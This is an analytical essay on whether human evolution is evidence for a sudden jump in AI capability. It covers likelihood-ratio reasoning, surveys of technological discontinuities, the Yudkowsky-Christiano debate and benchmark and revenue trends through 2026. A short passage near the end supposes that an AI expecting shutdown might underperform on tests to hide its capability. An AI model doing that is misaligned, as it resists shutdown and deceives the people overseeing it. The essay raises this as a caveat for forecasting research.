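A dramatic history is no evidence about AI if it is equally likely whether or not AI capability will jump. Its weight as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the history is under one hypothesis as under the other.

In an example with invented figures, a forecaster starts with a 30 per cent probability that AI capability will jump suddenly, which is odds of 3 to 7. She thinks that if AI is going to jump, intelligence would tend to jump in general, so she gives the human record a probability of 0.8 in that case and 0.4 otherwise. The record is twice as likely if AI is going to jump, so her odds double to 6 to 7 and her probability rises to about 46 per cent.

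She then considers whether the cause of the human jump also applies to AI, and decides there is only an even chance that the evolutionary record is evidence about AI. If it isn't, she gives the record a probability of 0.6 whether or not AI is going to jump. Averaging the two possibilities gives the record a probability of 0.7 if AI is going to jump and 0.5 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.4, and her probability of a jump in AI ends at 37.5 per cent.

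| Chance that the record bears on AI | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an AI discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 30% |
| 25% | 1.18 | 34% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 37.5% |
| 75% | 1.67 | 42% |
| 100% | 2 | 46% |

Doubt about a shared cause limits how much anyone can learn from even the most striking history. Suppose the forecaster decided that, if the record bears on AI, it would have been impossible unless AI was going to jump. The 0.4 would become 0, but with an even chance that the record is irrelevant, her probability of a jump would rise only to 50 per cent.

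Pope puts the chance of a shared cause close to zero. He imagines a car company whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from its accidents, since they would never do that. In his view, evolution's loss of nearly everything brains learned was a comparable mistake. He cites one AI method that, like evolution, put one learning process inside another, and used 10 to 40 times as much computing for the inner one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all the inner process.

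If Pope is right, the forecaster should stay at 30 per cent. If she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he is right, and that the record is evidence about AI if he is wrong, she should move to 33 per cent.

### Choosing the case and the measure afterwards

People who cite human evolution already know how it turned out. Elephants, dolphins and crows also evolved brains that were large compared with those of their ancestors, and none of them built cities. A forecaster who counted every such lineage would find that most never came to dominate the planet. Yudkowsky could answer that these animals never reached the critical level, but he would then need a way to identify that level without looking at which species succeeded.

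The choice of measure creates a similar problem. If each of ten independent measures has a 10 per cent chance of showing a large jump by accident, the chance that at least one will is 65 per cent. Measures of human success are not independent, but they departed from their earlier trends at very different times, so a writer can choose among several dates and sizes for the human jump.

Technology provides clearer examples. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, which worked for about a month in 1858, put the speed of sending a 140-character message 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend, according to AI Impacts. But the cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons caused an enormous jump in energy released per unit weight of explosive, but there is no clear jump in energy released per dollar.

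People can also choose a measure that makes a jump disappear. LEDs have improved very steeply since their invention, but a graph of the efficiency of all lighting since the candle shows much steadier progress. A commenter discussing nuclear weapons under *observed patterns around major technological advancements* complained about people who pick the time window and metric to fit a narrative and try to "dissolve historical discontinuities". The best protection is to choose the measure before seeing the result, which forecasters can still do for AI, though it is too late for human evolution.

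### Major transitions and invasive species

A forecaster who wants more than one case needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to AI to predict it. Hanson's growth modes are a very small one. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* briefly considers other parts of biology. Ngo thinks the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, in which most of the main animal groups appeared within a few tens of millions of years, could plausibly count as large evolutionary discontinuities.

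In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution, from the first groups of copying molecules to human language. The list includes only important transitions, so it can't show how often a new form of organisation transforms the world. Multicellular life is more informative because it evolved independently at least 25 times. Only a handful of those lineages, including animals, land plants and fungi, produced large and complex bodies. So the same kind of innovation usually had modest effects, and even animals took hundreds of millions of years to spread widely on land.

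Invasive species offer many more cases, including recorded failures. In 1935 sugar growers imported about a hundred cane toads into Australia, which is now thought to have more than 200 million. An old rule of thumb is that about one introduced species in ten establishes itself in the wild, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. In later counts, the rates were much higher for mammals and birds.

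Ngo doubts that invasions are good examples of a sudden gain in fitness. The toads arrived somewhere with plenty of food and few animals that could survive eating them, but they did not become more capable on the voyage. He makes a similar objection to runaway sexual selection, in which a preference for showy mates can rapidly exaggerate a feature such as the peacock's train. The change there is in which trait selection rewards. Invasions are a better guide to what happens when people put an existing AI system to a new use, since its impact could then jump even if its abilities stayed the same.

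### A survey of technological jumps

Technology has the best records. AI Impacts collected 38 trends in 21 areas, such as ship size, bridge spans and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Its researchers looked for innovations that might have caused a jump, then chose measures for which they could find data. They also asked the public for suggestions and, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example. Because they were looking for jumps, their results are at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar trends.

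They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were at least a century. They judged only 14 of those 39 to be clear breaks from a well-established trend. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, and the table gives one measure for each event.

| Event | Date | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
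| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun (German artillery) | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per unit weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
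| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

Much of the data is unreliable, but Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that she would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three events. An earlier AI Impacts page had called the default chance of any particular discontinuity "quite low". After the survey, she thought large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but the team later found many in places where it wasn't looking for them.

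The survey provides two possible starting points for a forecast. The average trend had one large, clear jump per thousand years, which implies about a 3 per cent chance of one in any 30 years. Such jumps also accounted for about 14 per cent of all progress in the average trend. If AI is going to pass some level of ability, such as that of a human expert, the 14 per cent figure is more relevant to whether it will do so in a jump, because a rare jump can pass many levels at once.

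A forecaster who started at 14 per cent instead of 30 would end at 25 per cent with a likelihood ratio of 2, and at 19 per cent with a ratio of 1.4. In these examples, her starting point affects her final estimate more than the evidence from human evolution does.

### Where the jumps occurred

The survey gives some support to Christiano's claim that people make smoother progress on what they are trying to improve. Sixteen of the trends measured product features that were desirable but not the product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. These trends contained 32 of the 39 jumps of a century or more. Six other trends came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and contained none. Six trends are too few to settle the matter, and Grace left open whether direct effort makes progress smoother.

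Some jumps happened because a technology improved steadily until it crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner a few years later. But planes could not compete with liners on the Atlantic crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When a plane did this in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the top crossing speed jumped suddenly even though planes' speed and range had improved steadily.

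Grace points out that people could have predicted such a jump by following the underlying trends. Rockets were gaining speed faster than planes, and a missile needs a certain speed to cross an ocean unpowered, so the first missile to do so was bound to be far faster than any plane. Similarly, if an AI can't be left alone with a job until it is reliable enough, it might seem to become useful suddenly, although anyone measuring its reliability would have seen the change coming.

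Jumps also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace inferred that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, though she called this a quick observation that needed checking. The fast progress may not last. Egyptian pyramid builders went from 62.5 metres to 146.5 within about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

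Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that did unusually well at recognising images in 2012, was only a few years ahead of trend. But the image trend covered just two years, and both trends concern narrow skills.

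### Whether AI resembles other technologies

Ngo's point that training, not engineers, determines most of the details of a modern AI system is also an objection to using the survey as a guide to AI. He would rather use fields that depend on a resource that is rapidly getting cheaper. Every field arguably resembles these, since all fields draw on a growing economy, but he would find examples of direct dependence more convincing.

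This is a good reason to give the survey less weight, though it doesn't show that AI progress will be jumpier. AlexNet was a trained network that depended on cheap computing power, and it caused no large jump. But it is only one case, so it has the same weakness as the human record.

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, disputes the idea that automated search will design general AI. He distinguishes between a search process and the program it finds. In human evolution, natural selection was the search process and the brain's way of working was the program. AI development would resemble this only if three things were true:

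- programmers run an automated search for a program that can think;
- the search does most of the real design work, and the programmers don't understand the result;
- the finished program can build up new knowledge without further help from the search.

Byrnes thinks two of these may be true of general AI, but probably not all three. He prefers to compare the human genome with the code engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning with training, and an adult with the trained system. In this comparison, engineers take the place of natural selection.

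Byrnes's first reason is that engineers rarely copy the way nature finds its designs. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not breed thousands of random aircraft. People also wrote all the well-known learning algorithms themselves. Byrnes thinks automated search works best for programs that are quick to run and very complicated, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take weeks to run and rely on fairly simple principles.

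His second reason is that each test of a candidate program might take weeks, months or over a year if the program has to learn about the world from nothing. At that rate, an automated search could not run enough tests to invent anything complicated. Programmers would inspect each result and improve the design themselves rather than wait decades for the search.

Third, a search would probably find a slow program. A neural network may learn to sort a list through a long series of multiplications, but a programmer who knew the system needed to sort lists could give it an ordinary sorting routine, which would be far faster. For a whole mind, Byrnes expects the difference in speed to be many orders of magnitude.

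He admitted that the comparison with evolution might hold if training produced a system that already knew a great deal and could extend that knowledge indefinitely. GPT-3 had the knowledge but only a limited ability to extend it. He doubted that training would produce both, because a system that already knows the answers has less need to learn how to find them. Language models that work through new problems at length come closer to doing both than GPT-3 did.

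Byrnes was writing about how people will build general AI, not how suddenly it will become powerful. If the human jump came from the way natural selection searches, as Christiano and Pope believe, his argument makes it less likely that AI development shares the cause of that jump. His argument matters less if the jump came from the design that natural selection found. A small improvement to a brain's learning algorithm might greatly increase what the brain can do, whether natural selection or an engineer came up with it.

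Two very similar minds can have very different effects. Early *Homo sapiens* had much the same brain as people today but far less influence on the world. Someone who compares AI with evolution therefore has to specify whether the likeness is in the search that produced the mind, the mind itself or its effects, and give a separate reason for each. These comparisons are also more useful for showing that something is possible than for estimating a number.

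### The only known arrival of general intelligence

The best defence of using the human case is that it is the only known arrival of general intelligence. None of the 38 trends in the survey of technologies records the arrival of a mind that can learn almost any subject. If general intelligence has some property that makes progress jump, studying ships and bridges won't reveal it. A forecaster who ignores human evolution because it is a single case is assuming that intelligence develops like everything else, which is the point in dispute.

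This is a good reason to include the case, but it doesn't make the case more representative. The forecaster in the illustration included it, and her probability rose by 7.5 percentage points. Such a rise might still be worth acting on, because safety methods that must exist before a sudden jump take years to develop.

The human case can also suggest causes of a sudden jump to look for in AI, such as more accurate copying of knowledge or a small change to a learning algorithm. Researchers can look for these causes in many AI systems, while they have only one human history to study.

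## How AI progress from 2021 to 2026 tested and changed the two readings

Between September and November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn their readings of human evolution into forecasts about AI. Progress since then has tested some of what they said.

### What each side expected in 2021

Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in each field until its output matched people's, and then to take about a year, not weeks, to double in value. Slightly better coding assistants would replace weak ones and make programming much faster well before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. For AI research, his milestone was a system that doubled the overall speed of progress. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three months.

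Yudkowsky thought general intelligence would start working, perhaps slowly at first, once enough pieces were in place, and then build up quickly, as it had in humans. He expected world output to stay near its usual trend until an AI could bypass the economy, partly because regulation would limit what weaker AI could do.

He illustrated this with cheetahs. Investors who wanted the fastest animals on Earth would have paid for better muscles and tendons. Humans can now outpace a cheetah by car, but building a car takes so much accumulated intelligence that they couldn't do it a thousand years ago. Even far-sighted investors would therefore have neglected brains until very late. General AI might likewise attract little money while specialised systems earned more, and then overtake them all.

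Christiano replied that the story has no equivalent of AI doing research. He compared running faster to being a better robot, whereas the valuable job is the research that improves robots. He argued that even AI that was mediocre at research would be worth a lot of money, so it would attract investment years before a takeoff. He also doubted that intelligence was of so little use to animals, and thought a human brain adapted to an elephant's body would beat a real elephant even without tools.

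Investment has so far matched Christiano's account. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies plan to invest 77 per cent more than the year before. Much of that investment is going into data centres for AI. Companies did not wait until the last moment to fund language models, the most general AI so far. The cheetah story could still apply to some other approach that few people are funding.

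The first test came during their discussion, when Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero as evidence that might falsify Christiano's view. EfficientZero learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play. An earlier program, MuZero, had used 200 million frames but also played better, and a better comparison put the improvement at about fourfold. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold gains, which would make this one close to normal. Yudkowsky conceded the point.

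Christiano accepted that AI had made some jumps. His best guess was that AlphaZero had put computer Go about ten years ahead of its trend, just enough to count as what AI Impacts calls a moderate discontinuity. He thought this happened because people had invested little in Go before, and he expected such jumps to become rarer as more money and people entered a field.

### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on one clear question to forecast, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded that he gave less than an 8 per cent chance of this happening at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16 per cent. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem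 at 4 per cent.

In 2024 Google's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad (IMO). No AI had reached a gold-medal score when Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* previewed the 2025 contest. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's announcement that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level within the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. A comment under Christiano's post says that a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming.

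Yudkowsky had thought an AI gold twice as likely as Christiano had, so the result favoured him by a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 1.1, because he had given that outcome a probability of 92 per cent and Yudkowsky had given it 84. But both had thought gold unlikely. Christiano was right about the hardest problem, because in both 2024 and 2025 no AI built before the contest solved the problem that counted as hardest under his rule.

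Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. That change implies that he considered gold about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it wasn't. He reasoned that gold would suggest AI progress depended more on engineering effort than on a slow increase in scale.

He also warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous, because automated theorem proving had attracted little investment, mattered little to the economy and had no clear trend to break. The medal showed that AI was advancing faster than he expected. But AlphaProof had missed gold by one point the year before, so the medal looks more like rapid progress than a leap from nothing, although AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems.

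### Trends that steepened

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Date | ECI | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
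| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | – | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | – | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. The rate then held nearly steady, at about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. By AI Impacts' formula, Astra's score arrived about three weeks ahead of the trend from GPT-5, or seven weeks if the earlier rate was 14 points a year, as Epoch AI later estimated.

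A straight line on this index can still reflect exponential growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. In the data that Cunningham, a METR economist, and his colleagues use to study AI research, about 15 points on the index correspond to a tenfold increase in effective computing power. The steady rise since 2024 therefore represents a roughly tenfold increase every year.

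Time horizons also began to rise faster. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent, and several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short or too few. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR placed Claude Mythos Preview at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. If the next model could do a month's work on its own, the same tests might again give "at least 16 hours" and miss the jump just as it started to matter most.

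Revenue is closer to what Christiano meant by usefulness. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that it has since reached nearly $70 billion. If that figure is right, revenue has grown even faster this year. But customers were paying for weaker models long before that, so AI became worth buying before it was a finished general intelligence.

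The wider economy has changed much less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. World output is not yet growing fast enough to double in four years. This doesn't refute Christiano's prediction that such growth would come before powerful AI, because powerful AI hasn't arrived either. The limited economic change is also what Yudkowsky expected before a sudden takeoff.

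No AI company has pulled far ahead of the others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found four companies within 25 points of one another in March 2026 on a leaderboard where people compare models' answers. With a 25-point gap, people would prefer the leader's answer about 54 per cent of the time. Christiano conceded in 2021 that humanity's lead over other species looked more like Yudkowsky's forecast than his own, but competition in AI has so far looked more like Christiano's.

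### Scores that leapt

Results on some individual tests look very different. ARC-AGI-3 places AI in unfamiliar games without explaining the rules, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

The September result depended heavily on the harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and keeps while it works. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports a score of 99.9 per cent with a harness that used memory features that OpenAI designed. The 62.7 per cent score comes from the standard harness and is the fairer one to compare with other models.

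The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43, but these changes can't explain most of the rise. Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to stay difficult for years now often last only months.

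Percentage scores make progress look more sudden than it is when a test's problems are all about equally hard. A model slightly too weak for them fails nearly all, and a somewhat better one solves most. Converting each score into odds is one way to allow for this. On ARC-AGI-3, the odds rose from about 0.005 to 0.43 in four months, and then to 1.7 in six weeks. They roughly tripled every month in both periods.

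On this scale, the leap becomes a steep but fairly even climb. But three results are too few to establish a trend, and choosing the scale after seeing them could hide a real jump. The test also had no earlier results, so we can't calculate how many years ahead of trend the September score was.

### Whether the metric created the jump

Researchers had already argued about this problem in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and no one could predict it from the smaller models' results. Its examples included arithmetic and answering questions in unfamiliar formats.

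*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) attributes many of these jumps to how the tests were scored. Over 92 per cent of the apparent cases in one large collection of tests appeared under one of two measures. One required the model to produce the whole answer exactly, and the other required it to give the correct option the highest probability. Neither measure detects progress that falls just short of a correct answer.

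A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 70 per cent of the time gets the whole answer right only 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per digit it succeeds 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's improvement at arithmetic looked much smoother when they gave credit for nearly correct answers. They also made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image-recognition networks by choosing a suitable measure.

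Some apparent thresholds may remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On several tests, performance stayed near chance until prediction reached a certain quality, even when scored with smoother measures.

A smoother measure also isn't always more relevant. An accountant who needs the right total gains little from nine correct digits out of ten. Partial credit may help researchers see an ability coming, but the ability can still become useful suddenly. Christiano's claim is about usefulness, so he needs a further reason to expect a smooth rise. The best one is Ngo's point that people can make up for an AI's weaknesses. AI companies' growing revenue suggests that people have done so in many jobs so far.

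### A threshold still ahead

The record since 2021 supports Christiano's claim for the range of ability AI has covered. It provides much less evidence about whether AI will reach a threshold later.

Smooth progress can lower the overall chance of a jump while raising the chance of one in the next stretch. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a threshold for a jump lies somewhere in the next ten equal stretches of progress, with each stretch equally likely to contain it. If AI gets through four stretches without a jump, the chance that there is a threshold falls to 37.5 per cent, but the chance of meeting it in the next stretch rises from 5 to 6.25 per cent.

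The evolutionary argument predicts a long uneventful period before a jump. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares two roughly fourfold increases in the number of neurons, one between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees and one between chimpanzees and humans. The first had little effect on the world, while the second had an enormous one. By analogy, AI developers could multiply the size of their models many times with ordinary results before one increase had an enormous effect. This would explain the recent record, but it would explain almost any uneventful record equally well, so the record isn't evidence for the argument.

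A powerful AI might also hide a jump in its capability. If it expected people to shut it down once they knew what it could do, it would have a reason to do badly on tests, and its scores could stay flat while its capability kept rising. Smooth benchmark results are therefore weaker evidence about any future system capable of such deception, but the possibility of deception is not itself evidence of a threshold.

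AI could also pass a threshold in its own development before anyone noticed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this threshold with a number like the reproduction number of a disease. If the number is above one, each improvement in AI leads to further improvements faster than research gets harder, so the gains compound, whereas below one they die away. Progress can still be rapid below one if something else, such as rising budgets, drives it, and it can start slowly above one.

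Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor had the same kind of threshold, but the speed of growth past it depends on how long each cycle takes. If gains grew by 5 per cent per development cycle and each cycle took six months, they would double in about seven years. Crossing the threshold would then matter greatly in the long run without causing a sudden takeoff.

### AI doing AI research

Christiano's milestone is progress becoming twice as fast, which makes AI research the most important place to look for a break in the trend. Anthropic describes a test of whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. The success rate rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

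Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures need independent checking. Despite the rise, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

These findings are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to eliminate half the time, and the remaining half would have to include the slowest parts, such as waiting for experiments to finish.

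Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the computing power for training stay fixed. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability

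Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than one. They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They set the third at 6.5, using the relation between computing power and the ECI. The second must then be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, so each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

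They estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The best Claude models had gained 16 ECI points since February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI coding tools. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56.

The survey very probably overstates the benefit, which suggests the loop is even weaker. But the average may hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have brought a gain of more than 15 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

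The return to research is just as uncertain. They cite a recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, not threefold. With the other figures unchanged, that would raise the strength of the loop to about 1.2. The strength would fall below one again if research effort were growing more than about 3.7-fold a year. That is quite possible, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which measurements matter than for ruling out an acceleration.

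Even a strong loop may not last, because researchers could run short of computing power for experiments or AI could use up the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a test, from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI might rapidly improve its own performance in mathematics and software but progress more slowly elsewhere. That would not reproduce the sudden generality that Yudkowsky sees in human evolution.

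### How the positions moved

By late 2021 Yudkowsky already thought he had been too cautious about how early AI would become general, and partly blamed his years of arguing with Hanson. He also thought it less likely than before that a small team with little money would suddenly beat the large companies, since many recent advances had depended on enormous computing budgets. He still expected a new component to make progress take off rather than speed up steadily.

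His 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts more weight on the part of Soares's evolutionary argument about goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to end up with goals its developers did not intend, just as people did not adopt the goal of leaving many descendants. The book's online supplement still uses the similarity of human and chimpanzee brains to argue that AI may cross a threshold.

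However, their main warning does not require a sudden jump. Developers can test safety methods only on AI too weak to destroy humanity, and then have to rely on those methods with AI strong enough to do so. Even if capability rose smoothly from one to the other, the first failure could be fatal. Gradual progress would weaken the warning, though, because developers could learn from systems much closer to the dangerous level.

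Byrnes's *Foom & Doom* (2025) argues more directly for a sudden jump. He expects the decisive advance to come from a new kind of AI that learns more as the human brain does, not from language models. This AI might look unimportant until it is very little research away from superhuman ability, and it might not need enormous computing power. He bases this on the learning method he thinks the brain uses, not on how quickly humans evolved.

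Trends in language models can't refute Byrnes's forecast, because he thinks those models learned much of their ability by imitating people. But his forecast is right only if a powerful idea stays undeveloped while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year looking for better AI. Christiano would expect investors to notice the idea while it was still weak. The cheetah story still applies, but more narrowly, because the neglected branch is now one approach to general AI rather than general AI as a whole.

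Economists and forecasters have begun to measure what Yudkowsky tried to infer from hominin brains in 2013. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI did all software research while hardware stayed the same. The answer depends mainly on how much software efficiency rises when research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if efficiency more than doubles and slows down if it less than doubles. In 2026, Davidson and three economists extended this approach to feedback loops that also run through hardware and the wider economy.

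These measurements come from AI research, so nobody has to guess whether developers resemble natural selection or how many months of research equal a million years of evolution. Researchers can also repeat them as AI improves, which is impossible with hominins. But the measurements rely on existing trends. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research by assuming that algorithms improve at a roughly constant rate, and they don't expect this to hold if self-improvement takes over. If AI does have a threshold like the one Yudkowsky sees between apes and humans, returns measured below it could look ordinary.
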